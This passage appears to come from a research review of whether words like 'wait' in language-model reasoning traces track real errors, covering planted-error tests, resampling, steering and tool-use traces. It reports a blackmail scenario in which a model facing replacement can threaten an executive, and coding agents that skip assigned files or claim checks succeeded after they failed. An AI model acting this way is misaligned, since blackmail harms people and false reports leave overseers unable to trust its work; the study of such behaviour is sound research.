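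A miss is ambiguous too, because a model can bypass an error silently. In a biology question, Jia and Mu planted the claim that the Golgi apparatus is the main site of energy production in cells. A model could avoid this error by objecting with "Actually" or by continuing with correct reasoning about mitochondria, but a search for markers would count only the objection as a hit.

### What one "wait" is worth

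The hit rate is the probability of "wait" given an error. Someone reading a trace needs the probability of an error given "wait", which also depends on how common errors are. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 steps are wrong, and a model's own errors prompt "wait" as often as planted ones do.

| In 1,000 steps, 100 of them wrong | OLMo-3 base model | Final RL-Zero checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps followed by "wait" | 47 | 74 |
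| Correct steps followed by "wait" | 179 | 229 |
| Chance of an error if "wait" follows | 21% | 24% |
| Chance of an error if it does not | 7% | 4% |

When the model writes "wait", the chance that the step before it was wrong roughly doubles, from 10% to 21% in the base model and 24% after RL. Most uses of "wait" still follow a correct step, because correct steps are much more common. The absence of "wait" is also evidence that the step was correct, and it is stronger evidence after RL.

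The two checkpoints look similar only because the example gives them the same error rate. RL raised OLMo-3's accuracy on MATH-500 from 52% to 85%, so it probably made wrong steps rarer. If the share of wrong steps had fallen from 15% to 5%, the chance of an error given a "wait" would have fallen from 29% to 13%, even though the word had become more sensitive to errors. A rule that assigns a fixed amount of doubt to every "wait" would therefore need recalibrating for each checkpoint, as Kou and colleagues recommend.

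### The prediction that failed

Before their main experiments, Kou and colleagues registered the prediction that RL would weaken the connection between markers and errors, a kind of loss of meaning that linguists call bleaching. Outcome RL gives the same credit to every token in a trace that reaches the right answer, so it reinforces a "wait" that precedes a needless check along with one that precedes a useful correction. Kou and colleagues expected more false alarms but no increase in sensitivity.

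False alarms did rise, but sensitivity also rose, and by more than the margin they had set for rejecting the prediction. They report that the prediction failed, and the result is more credible because it wasn't the one they were looking for. The result fits better with a simpler account in which RL makes a model better at detecting errors and the marker reflects that, though this doesn't explain the extra false alarms.

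The change also depended on the training that came before RL. In the 7B OLMo-3 Think model, where RL followed fine-tuning on traces, *d′* for the full list of markers rose only from 0.82 to 1.02, and *c* hardly changed. In the 32B version, *d′* fell from 0.97 to 0.86, which could be noise, and the model became slightly more reluctant to use markers. Kou and colleagues had registered a prediction that it would become less reluctant.

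### Corrupted reasoning during pretraining

Kou and colleagues' base model had already seen reasoning traces in mid-training. To find out whether a model can respond to errors before it sees such traces, researchers have to test it on planted errors earlier in training. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters this way, on six sets of problems covering arithmetic, logic, short Python functions and trivia.

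Larger models altered correct solutions so that they led to a wrong answer. The researchers gave each checkpoint the problem and the corrupted solution, usually followed by "Wait,", and let it continue. They scored the result in two ways:

- *Explicit reflection* means that the continuation acknowledges and addresses a mistake, whether or not the final answer is right. DeepSeek-V3 decided which continuations did so.
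- *Implicit reflection* means that the final answer is right but DeepSeek-V3 found no such acknowledgement.

In 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set, the checkpoint recovered from at least one corrupted solution. This is a low bar, since some sets contain more than 8,000 problems. More informatively, accuracy rose with pretraining compute, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.84 across the six sets, and on the arithmetic problems most of the gain came with explicit reflection. After 198 billion of its eventual 4 trillion training tokens, the 7B model could continue "Wait," with "we forgot the cow!" and correct its count to 8.

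The researchers supplied the "Wait," in that example. Kou and colleagues report that the finished OLMo-2 7B base model writes the word only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, so a model can respond usefully to a marker it rarely writes.

The implicit category is much harder to interpret, because it includes every correct answer without an acknowledgement. It counts a model as reflecting even if the model ignored the corrupted solution, remembered the answer or guessed correctly. Implicit accuracy rose with pretraining on trivia questions, which a model can often answer from memory, but hardly changed on the arithmetic sets. DeepSeek-V3 also missed between 24% and 39% of the explicit reflections that human annotators found. If 70 of 100 correct answers contained an acknowledgement and DeepSeek-V3 found 71% of those, the implicit category would contain about 50 answers instead of 30.

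### No trigger, "Wait," and "Wait, I made a mistake"

To isolate the effect of the trigger, Essential AI compared "Wait," with no trigger and with "Wait, I made a mistake". Models recovered from some errors even without a trigger, and did so more often as pretraining progressed. They did best when the trigger admitted a mistake, and "Wait," fell in between. Its accuracy closely matched a mixture of the other two:

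*accuracy with "Wait," = e × B + (1 − e) × A*

Here *e* is the share of continuations with explicit reflection after "Wait,", *B* is the accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and *A* is the accuracy from implicit reflection without a trigger. If *e* were 40%, *B* 50% and *A* 10%, accuracy with "Wait," would be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26%. So when "Wait," led a model to acknowledge an error, the model did about as well as if it had been told about one, and otherwise "Wait," made little difference.

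Essential AI concludes that explicit reflection causes the improvement. This is plausible, but a model may also acknowledge an error because it has already found it, in which case it would have corrected the error without the acknowledgement.

A more serious problem is that every solution in this test contained an error. A model that always wrote "I made a mistake" would have had a perfect hit rate, and there were no correct solutions on which to measure false alarms. Explicit reflection could have risen during pretraining because the models got better at detecting errors, because they became more likely to write that they had made one after "Wait,", or both. Accuracy rose too, so the second explanation is unlikely to be the whole one. Still, the study is better evidence that base models can correct a planted error than that they can tell a wrong solution from a right one.

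### Whose error it is

A model's response also depends on who appears to have made the mistake. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In the simplest cases, this was a wrong answer such as 1 + 1 = 3. Tsui defines the blind spot as

*1 − (accuracy after the model's error) / (accuracy after the user's error)*.

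A model that recovers from 60% of the errors in the user's message but 21% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop in recovery. The average over 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. On school arithmetic problems, the models wrote about 2.8 times as many correction markers when the error was in the user's message. Knowledge can't explain the difference, since the errors were identical. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, which Tsui attributes to examples of correction in their training data.

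Adding "Wait" after the model's error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Part of this effect may come from keeping the model from stopping, because some models ended their reply after the wrong answer. Adding "But" or "However" would also have kept them going, yet it helped less, so the choice of word probably matters too.

### Errors and other disruptions

A planted error is both wrong and something the model probably would not have written. The model might write "Wait" in response to the unexpected text rather than the error.

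von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested a wider range of disruptions. They took correct traces from nine reasoning models, cut them at five points and altered the text before letting the model continue. Some changes introduced false mathematics. Others inserted random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the opening of an unrelated trace. The models usually still reached the right answer, although random or irrelevant text could more than triple the length of a trace.

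Phrases of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check" accompanied these recoveries. Most of the disruptions contained no mathematical error, so the model may produce these phrases in response to anything that looks wrong with the text. Kou and colleagues compared the disrupted solutions only with untouched ones, so their test can't separate a response to mathematical errors from this broader response. Replacing a step with one that is correct but unusual would show how much of the response to an error comes from the step being unexpected.

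Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. When another model rewrote a trace in more formal prose without changing its content, the original model then expressed less doubt and solved fewer problems. An opening such as "Okay, so I need to solve this problem" became "To solve this problem, I need to find", and the model presumably continued in the new style. So whether a marker appears depends on the style of the preceding text as well as its correctness. The lower accuracy suggests that expressing less doubt did some harm, but the change of style may itself be responsible, as with prompt suppression.

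### Planted errors and a model's own

A planted arithmetic slip in an otherwise correct solution is probably easier for a model to catch than most of its own errors. Researchers usually plant errors in problems the model can solve, while its own errors occur mostly on harder problems. When a model checks its own work, it may also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error.

Phan and colleagues measured both kinds of error in the same models. When they planted errors in school arithmetic problems, three distilled R1 models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though their reasoning had ended at a wrong one. These models openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of traces. Qwen3-4B did so in 42.7%, and in 81.9% on a set of harder problems.

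Without planted errors, the models very rarely gave a right answer after wrong reasoning, doing so on at most 1.9% of all problems. The 8B model's reasoning ended at a wrong answer on 17.5% of the arithmetic problems, and it recovered on 1.9% of the problems, or 11% of its failures. No model recovered from a larger share of its failures on either problem set. Even when recovery is measured more fairly, as a share of failures, the R1 models recovered from planted errors in arithmetic problems at least five times as often as from their own.

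Theron studied 2,017 errors that four instruction-tuned models made on their own while stating their confidence after every step. At the first error, average confidence was still between 95% and nearly 100%. In Llama-3.1-8B, confidence that the solution was on track fell by at least 10 points at 8.7% of errors and 4.1% of comparable correct steps, a *d′* of about 0.4. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 1.6% and 1.4%, a *d′* of about 0.05. These results are not directly comparable with Kou and colleagues', because stated confidence is a different signal from "wait" and these are not reasoning models. But they show that a model can make an error with almost no visible sign of doubt.

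The model's activations may still reflect the error. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe to predict from activations whether a reasoning trace would be correct. Given one correct and one wrong trace, the probe ranked the correct one higher 95% of the time, and 79% of the time from the first step alone. A classifier that used surface features of the text did so 59% of the time, where chance is 50%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect errors they do not express. But because the probe worked from the first step, it may partly be detecting hard problems before the model has made any error. In either case, the wording of these traces was a poor guide to whether they were correct.

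### Markers without repairs

Kou and colleagues end their test two sentences after the error, so they count a marker as a hit whether or not the model goes on to fix the error. Three other studies suggest that the difference between producing a marker and fixing the error matters.

In Essential AI's study, checkpoints also continued from their own wrong solutions. The table shows how strongly explicit reflection and accuracy each correlated with pretraining compute.

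| Problem set | Planted errors: reflection / accuracy | Own errors: reflection / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.77 / 0.73 | 0.88 / 0.44 |
| GSM8K | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.26 |
| Python, find the input | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.69 |
| TriviaQA | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.73 / 0.09 |

With planted errors, acknowledgements and correct answers generally increased together. With their own errors, models became more likely to acknowledge a mistake, but in three of these four sets there was much less evidence that they got better at fixing it. This is partly because the researchers kept only problems that every checkpoint of a given size had got wrong, which left little room for accuracy to improve.

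*FoE* (2026) covers reasoning models that write several solutions in one trace. When the researchers inserted a prompt pointing out an error, some models corrected it, some denied or kept it, and some made what the paper calls a "fake correction". True corrections were more common in the first solution, while refusals and fake corrections were the main responses in later ones.

Theron measured both repairs and false alarms. He marked a step with 10% confidence and told Llama-3.1-8B to re-examine its work whenever confidence was below 50%. After a real error, the model used backtracking language in 92.3% of continuations but reached the right answer in only 32.5%. After a correct step, it used such language in 91.7% and reached the right answer in 53.4%, compared with 76.2% when the same step was marked with 95% confidence. The *d′* for backtracking language was about 0.04, so under this instruction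 the language carried almost no information about whether the step was wrong.

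## Resampling and steering as tests of what a category does

Resampling measures how much each step in a trace changed the answer the model was likely to reach. It uses traces the model wrote itself, whereas a planted error tests the model on a mistake a researcher chose. It also avoids the selection problem in comparing traces with and without a reasoning shift, because the continuations share the same text up to the step being tested.

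### Estimating a step's advantage

A step's advantage, *A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)*, is the probability of reaching a chosen answer after the step minus the probability before it. Du and colleagues mostly chose the original trace's answer, whether or not it was correct. They split traces into steps at blank lines and generated 50 continuations from each point between steps.

Fifty continuations give only a rough estimate. If the true probability is 0.5, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 0.07, and the standard error of a difference between two such estimates is 0.10. A measured advantage of 0.15 could easily be chance. A researcher testing one step at a time would need about 392 continuations from each point to detect a true change of 0.1 four times out of five. Some traces have hundreds of steps, so testing each step separately would also produce many false positives.

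Du and colleagues therefore pool neighbouring steps. They assume that the probability stays level for a while and then jumps, and they use an algorithm called PELT to find the jumps. If *K* of the *N* continuations in a level stretch reach the chosen answer, the cost of that stretch is

*C = −[K log p̂ + (N − K) log(1 − p̂)]*, with *p̂ = K/N*.

PELT divides the trace to minimise the total misfit plus a fixed penalty for each jump. Suppose about 26 of 50 continuations reach the answer from each of 20 successive points, and about 47 of 50 from each of the next 20. Treated as a single stretch, the 40 points have a misfit of about 1,167. Splitting them in the middle lowers it to about 919, a reduction far larger than the penalties of 5 to 8 that Du and colleagues used. They set the penalty so that PELT would find a jump in at most 2% of simulated traces that had none.

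A step is consequential if its advantage, positive or negative, is larger than 0.1. A jump counts only if there is at least a 95% probability that its true size exceeds 0.1 and it can be attributed to one particular step. Of the 17,310 jumps that PELT found, 7,563 met both conditions, with a median size of about 0.31.

These labels replicate. When Du and colleagues split the continuations into two halves, 97% to 99% of the steps identified as consequential in one half also passed in the other, compared with only 10% to 36% for tests of single steps. But the method misses about half of all jumps of 0.15, and it can wrongly credit a single step when the probability climbs gradually, as it did in 81% of simulated climbs spread over five steps. A step labelled "inconsequential" may therefore still have an effect, because the label means only that the method detected no lasting effect of more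 than 0.1.

### Similar wording, different effects

In one trace, the model was solving a competition geometry problem. At step 220 it wrote "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and decided to check again. The probability of its final answer, which was correct, did not change. At step 305 it wrote "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". This time it found a sign error, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

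A keyword search would treat the two steps identically, and most definitions of reflection would cover both. The second step's wording is usefully different in that it names a specific possible error. Only someone who worked through the coordinates would know that this doubt was right, though a reader might reasonably guess that specific doubts matter more than vague ones. If point A had been in the correct place, the same sentence would have introduced a check that changed nothing.

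### Consequential steps by category

To see which kinds of step tend to be consequential, Du and colleagues sampled 1,800 responses to mathematics problems from each of three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They switched off the models' thinking mode, which produces much longer traces, but also took a smaller sample from the 1.7B model with it on. GPT-5.4-mini sorted the steps into the eight categories of *Thought Anchors*, plus one for formatting.

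Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2% of the 1.7B model's steps with thinking off and about 0.5% with it on. Most steps in every category were inconsequential. In correct responses with thinking off, uncertainty management (which includes doubt and backtracking) and self-checking had the highest rates of consequential steps. The ranking was similar at all three model sizes. With thinking on, active computation and uncertainty management had the highest rates.

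This is some of the best evidence that a reflection category can track an effect on the outcome. The labels came from the text and the effects were measured by resampling, so the association cannot be explained by both relying on words such as "wait". However, responses with thinking off contained few steps of either reflective kind, so their rates are uncertain.

The rates also depend on when in a trace each kind of step occurs. If 98% of continuations already reach the final answer, no step can raise that figure by more than two points. Models may mostly express doubt before the answer is settled and run routine checks afterward. Steps that express doubt would then be consequential more often, even if a check at the same point would have been just as useful. Comparing categories only among steps with similar values of *V(s)* would remove this bias.

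### Predicting importance from the text

Du and colleagues also tested whether a language model can tell which steps are consequential by reading the trace. They gave four Qwen models the problem, the target answer, the full response and one step, and asked them to estimate the step's advantage. The best judge did only slightly better than chance. Its precision, averaged over all levels of recall, was 0.065, compared with about 0.02 for guessing. Sampling noise in the labels limited the highest achievable score to about 0.6.

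Fine-tuning the same models to act as critics helped mainly on responses that ended in a wrong answer. The table shows how many of the stronger critics' top-ranked 0.5% of steps were consequential. The ceiling comes from predicting the labels with half of the continuations.

| Responses | Test problems | Critics | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | From the same sets as the training problems | 55–60% | about 61% |
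| Incorrect | AMC 2023 | 55–72% | about 61% |
| Correct | From the same sets as the training problems | 8–16% | 72% |
| Correct | AMC 2023 | 18–29% | 56% |

Incorrect responses may be easier for critics because their consequential steps are often statements of the final answer, which a critic can learn to flag. The critics found few of the consequential steps in correct responses, which are the ones that should be called "aha moments".

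A likely reason is that a trace records only what the model did, while advantage also depends on what it could have done instead. A check that exposes an error has an advantage close to zero if nearly every other continuation would have caught the error too, even if the check looks decisive. Better critics might still do better, although larger ones hardly improved on smaller ones here. For now, we should not expect even a labeller that reads the whole trace and ignores stock phrases to identify a segment's effect on the outcome.

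### Why a high starting value does not mean an early solution

The same data seem to bear directly on the dispute over aha moments. Du and colleagues tracked the probability of the *correct* answer through each response. This probability was clearly above one half from the first step in 24% of the 1.7B model's responses with thinking off, and in 61% with thinking on. They conclude that thinking helps mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins", not because the model recovers more often along the way.

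The conclusion goes further than the measurement supports, because a high starting value shows that a model is reliable on a problem but not what makes it reliable. The starting value comes from complete continuations, including every check and correction the model makes. Suppose a model makes a mistake in half of its attempts and always corrects it. Its probability of success is 1 at the start, after the mistake and after the correction, so no step has any advantage, even though half of its successes depend on a correction.

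Du and colleagues accept that a necessary step can have zero advantage. In their example, a model must compute a subexpression to evaluate a logical expression correctly, but the step has zero advantage because the model always computes it.

### How *Thought Anchors* measures importance

Bogdan and colleagues, who compare a sentence with its alternatives, generated 100 continuations with the sentence *S* in place and 100 from just before it. From the second group they kept only those in which the model wrote a sentence *T* with a different meaning. The importance of *S* is

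*D_KL[p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A)]*,

where *A* is the final answer with *S* in place and *A′* is the final answer after the replacement. The KL divergence, *D_KL*, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

A little algebra shows how far advantage can understate a habit. Let *π* be the probability that the model writes step *a* at a given point, and let *Q̄* be the average probability of success when it writes something else. Then

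*V = πQ + (1 − π)Q̄*, and so *A = (1 − π)(Q − Q̄)*.

Suppose a model makes a needed check in 90% of attempts, and succeeds 95% of the time with the check and 45% without it. The overall success rate, *V*, is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90. The advantage of the check is only 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, so it does not count as consequential, even though skipping it lowers the success rate by 50 percentage points. Comparing the check with its alternatives is therefore a better way to find out whether training gave a model a useful habit of checking.

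The KL divergence also covers every possible answer and doesn't show whether a sentence makes the correct one more or less likely. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.5 with or without the sentence, but the sentence changes the probabilities of two wrong answers from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.4. The advantage for the correct answer is zero, but the divergence is about 0.42. A sentence can therefore count as important by this measure even if it only changes which wrong answer is more likely.

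In practice, comparing alternatives is harder than estimating an advantage. When a model nearly always writes the same thing, few replacements differ from the original, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten differing replacements. Wording can also affect the estimate, because the test for a different meaning relies on sentence embeddings (vectors meant to represent meaning). It treats two sentences as different if their cosine similarity is below 0.8, the median for originals and their replacements. If "Let me double-check" and "I'd better redo that sum" fall below this threshold, the test compares two ways of starting the same check, and the check will seem unimportant.

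### Where the two rankings agree

Bogdan and colleagues applied their measure to 20 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time. They left out sentences that came after the model had settled on an answer. Among the common categories, plan generation and uncertainty management had the most influence, ahead of fact retrieval and active computation. R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed a similar pattern. Self-checking sentences in the Qwen model's traces tended to come in the second half and had less influence.

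Both studies therefore rank uncertainty management high and self-checking lower in models that produce long reasoning traces. They disagree about active computation, which was near the top for Du and colleagues' thinking model. Segment size may partly explain this, since a paragraph can contain both the decision to try a calculation and the calculation itself.

In one of the 20 traces, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for 20, counting four bits for each of the five digits. In sentence 13 it switched to converting the number to decimal first, and its expected accuracy rose sharply. The calculations that followed gave the correct answer, 19, but the model was already likely to reach it before they began.

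Forcing the model to answer straight after sentence 13 missed this change, because the model had not yet done the conversion. Across the traces, active computation ranked first when measured by forced answers. The studies of commitment boundaries and probability jumps also relied on early answers, so they may have attributed changes to calculations when an earlier plan had caused them.

A sentence can also influence the later text without improving the answer. In another trace, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. After calculating a difference of 89, it wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence raised by 0.32 the probability that the model would go through its steps again. But the model had counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, so the difference should have been 90. Its further checking did not find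 this mistake, and its final answer was still wrong.

### Content that returns after removal

Replacing a sentence once may not remove what it contributed. If "let me check this" is replaced but the model writes something similar three sentences later, the comparison will underestimate how much the check contributed. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) resampled repeatedly until the content no longer appeared in the rest of the trace, and only then compared the outcomes.

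One resampling test used a scenario in which a model that is about to be replaced can blackmail the executive responsible. When a sentence was replaced only once, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. When its content was kept out entirely, planning sentences stood out as more important. Statements about the model's own survival had almost no effect, although a reader might take them for the motive. Replacing a sentence only once could also understate the importance of verification, because a model that checks habitually can easily check a little later.

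Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences expressing doubt, a pause or ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or copied from other traces changed the rate of blackmail very little. Sentences that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases reduced the rate to zero. Experiments that insert a bare "Wait" may therefore underestimate the effect of a model's own reconsideration. But the model's own sentences also tend to fit the situation, like the doubt about point A, so their content may explain the difference better than their tone.

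### Steering a base model with induced categories

Resampling tests individual steps, whereas steering tests whole categories. After inducing categories from activations, Venhoff and colleagues used them to push base models towards the behaviour of reasoning models trained from them. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model follows along:

1. At each token, the two models' predictions are compared. If they agree, the base model continues unaided.
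2. If they disagree, the autoencoder reads the reasoning model's activation and selects the strongest category, *c*.
3. The hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activation *h*, giving *h + α(h, c)v_c*. A small network sets the strength, *α*.

The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid recovers:

*(hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)*.

The fairest comparison is between the three pairs that share Qwen2.5-32B as their base.

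| Reasoning model | Test set | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 93.6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | MATH-500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 31.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | MATH-500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 29.1% |
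| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

Over three test sets, the four Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs recovered about 76% of the gap on average. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distillation, but the average reaches that figure only if QwQ-32B is included. The four distilled pairs alone average about 8.5%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours its base model already has, while distillation adds or changes the behaviours themselves.

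They also disabled parts of the hybrid for two Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs. The intact hybrid recovered about 77%. Choosing the category at random at each point reduced recovery to 20–28%, and replacing the learned vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model. The choice of category therefore matters a great deal, but the ablation doesn't show that the category names are right.

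### What the vectors may carry

The training objective allows the vectors to capture wording. Venhoff and colleagues ran the base model over the reasoning model's traces, found the tokens that the base model would not have chosen, and trained each vector to make those tokens more likely. If many of the tokens in a category are "Therefore" or "Let's", its vector will learn to make those words more likely. Using a random category would then hurt performance by encouraging the wrong words at the wrong time, so wording could also explain the ablation result.

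Producing the right words could also raise accuracy. The base models received only the question and a cue for the answer, while the reasoning models were also told to reason step by step. Venhoff and colleagues kept the base models' prompt minimal so that any reasoning would come from the vectors. But the accuracy of Qwen2.5 base models can depend strongly on the prompt. A vector that made the model write "Let's break down the problem step by step" might close much of the accuracy gap between base and reasoning models by having the same effect as a better prompt. A useful control would be a base model given the step-by-step instruction but no vectors.

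Venhoff and colleagues argue that the interventions are too sparse to determine the answers, since the Open-Reasoner-Zero hybrids steer only about 5% to 12% of tokens. This is plausible, but sparsity alone doesn't rule out the possibility that the choice of vectors conveys the answer. In a 500-token response, 12% is 60 interventions, and choosing one of 15 categories each time could in principle convey more than 200 bits, far more than a numerical answer needs. Nothing suggests that the vectors work this way.

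Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B hardly ever writes "wait", so its categories and vectors cannot depend on that word, though they could depend on others, such as "Step 4:" or "Now, let's". None of this model's 15 categories is for backtracking or verification, so the result is not mainly about reflection. On MATH-500, the hybrid used "Performing Calculations" most often, at 37% of steered tokens. The strongest steering evidence therefore concerns calculation and the organisation of a solution, where a sentence's form is already a fairly good guide to its role. The pairs whose lists have categories centred on "wait" recovered little.

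The category names can also misdescribe what the hybrid is doing. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, "Problem Restatement" accounted for 82% of steered tokens on MATH-500, but the model is unlikely to have been restating the problem at most of those tokens. This may be because the autoencoder learned from activations averaged over whole sentences, but during steering it classifies the activation at a single token.

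Conversely, a model can check its work even when there is no category for checking. In one published example, the Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B hybrid had to maximise |*a*| + |*b*| + |*c*| for a quadratic that stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from 0 to 1. It reached a maximum of 1, wrote that this "seems to be an underestimation", and tried *a* = 8, *b* = −8 and *c* = 1. It tested these values against its constraints and gave the correct answer, 17. The unsteered base model got the problem wrong. The vectors that fired had names such as "Performing Calculations" and "Generating Candidate Answers", so either they encouraged checking although their names don't mention it, or the base model checked its own work after the vectors had changed its reasoning.

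### Averages and single segments

A category can have a real effect on average and still reveal little about any individual step. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 steps are consequential. Of the 1,000 steps labelled uncertainty management, 60 are consequential, compared with 140 of the other 9,000. Labelled steps are nearly four times as likely to be consequential (6% against 1.6%), and a study of this size would easily detect the difference. Yet someone who treated only the labelled steps as consequential would be wrong on 94% of them and would miss 70% of the steps that are consequential.

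Steering averages over even more. Each vector is derived from many positions in many traces, and the gap recovered is a total over hundreds of problems. A vector could raise accuracy substantially while helping at only one position in twenty, and there would be no way to tell from the total which positions they were.

The effect of a segment also depends on its context. Du and colleagues gave the 1.7B model 100 moral dilemmas with thinking on. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt mentioned an expert's opinion, only 15% did, although the responses were nearly as long and still weighed arguments for and against. The hint had usually made the conclusion so likely that nothing in the trace could change it much.

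Macar and colleagues deliberately measured average effects rather than the effects of individual sentences when they studied how Qwen3-8B screens a job applicant's résumé. They generated thousands of traces, grouped similar sentences into clusters and ran only one new continuation from each sentence. A single continuation ends in yes or no, so it gives very little evidence about the effect of the sentence before it. Averaged over hundreds of similar sentences, the results showed that calling a candidate overqualified pushed the model towards rejection. Testing whether one particular remark had that effect would have required many continuations from that remark. At 50 continuations per step, testing every step of a 300-step trace would take about 15,000 continuations.

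## Labels checked against calls and results in tool-use traces

A tool-use trace records what a model did as well as what it wrote. It contains each call, its arguments, and the result or error message that came back. The model writes the call but not the result. For example, *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) pauses the model whenever it finishes a block of code, runs the code in a separate program and inserts the output before the model continues.

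In tool-use traces, researchers can compare a phrase such as "let me check" with the calls the model made and the results they returned. In the robe problem, a calculator call would have shown whether DeepSeek-R1 redid 2 + 1 or only copied the result.

Code in a trace is not always executed. *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) limits the number of calls per response and ignores any code the model writes after reaching the limit. Event labels should therefore come from the execution log, not from the code in the text.

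### Verification and backtracking as events

A call counts as verification if it meets four conditions:

1. The trace already contains a claim, such as a value or a statement that a function works.
2. The call could have returned something that contradicts the claim.
3. The call returned a usable result.
4. The model then used the result, keeping the claim if the result agreed with it and reopening the claim if it did not.

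The last condition makes this stricter than the phrase-free definition for plain text, which required only a test that could have exposed an error.

Backtracking requires a failure, which can be an error message, a failed test or a result that contradicts a claim. The model's next relevant call or plan must drop whatever failed. A rewritten function or a different search strategy can qualify, but repeating the same call with the same arguments does not.

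When a tool result agrees with a model's claim, it is hard to tell whether the model used the result, because a model that ignored it would carry on in the same way. Researchers could replace the result with a contradictory one and see whether the model reacts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment of this kind, in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. A model that responds to error messages may therefore respond less reliably to ordinary results.

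Existing event rules mostly concern failures. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) defines a failed action as a call that returns an execution error, which a program can detect. Verification is harder to automate because someone has to find the earlier claim and decide whether the result could have contradicted it. *StateMirror* (2026) studied "hallucinated" tool calls by coding agents with a method that might also suit verification. Fixed rules selected candidates from execution failures and rejected commands, and people then decided which were hallucinated, confirming 9,595.

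### One coding trace, labelled three ways

Suppose a coding agent has to write a program for a car park that charges 2 euros for each hour or part of an hour, up to 20 euros a day.

1. **Announced and executed.** The model writes a fee function that rounds down to whole hours. It writes "61 minutes should cost 4 euros. Let me check", runs the function on 61 minutes and gets 2. It changes the function to round up, runs it again and gets 4.
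2. **Announced but never executed.** The model adds the daily maximum and writes "I've double-checked the maximum, and it works." The log contains no call that tests a long stay.
3. **Executed without announcement.** The model writes a function for the length of a stay and describes it as covering stays past midnight. Without comment, it runs the function on a stay from 23:30 to 00:15 and gets −1,395 minutes. It changes the function to add a day to negative results, and the next run returns 45.
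4. **Executed with the result ignored.** The model writes "Let me verify everything" and runs twelve tests. One fails. The model reports that all the tests passed.

The word list in the table contains "check" and "verify". The text-only judge reads the model's prose without the calls or results.

| | Word list | Text-only judge | Event rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced and executed | Verification | Verification | Verification, then backtracking |
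| Announced but never executed | Verification | Probably verification | Neither |
| Executed without announcement | Neither | Neither | Verification, then backtracking |
| Executed with the result ignored | Verification | Verification | Neither |

If the judge accepts the claim about the daily maximum, it agrees with the word list on all four passages, but both agree with the event rule about verification on only one. The totals hide most of this disagreement, because the text labels give three verifications and the event rule gives two. A judge that also saw the calls and results could label all four passages correctly.

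Real agents also report checks they did not make, or claim success after a check failed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. In *VISTA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) audited agents that build applications from design mockups, and flagged a failed check followed by a claim of success in 8.3% of traces. In one of these, a verification script stopped because a download program was missing, but the agent reported in its closing message that the login and page checks had succeeded.

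### Repaired code as an "aha moment"

The dispute over aha moments extends to models that learn to use tools through RL. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to use a Python interpreter, first by fine-tuning it on traces containing code and then with outcome RL. They report an "aha moment" of code self-correction and support the claim with one example they chose.

In the example, the model has to find how often a simple rule for making change uses the fewest coins. Its code calls a function, "greedy", that it has not defined, and the interpreter returns an error. The model writes "Oops, the functions need to be defined in the same scope", adds the definition and runs the code successfully. The record would show a real repair even without the "Oops". But the error message names the missing function, so the repair needs little diagnosis.

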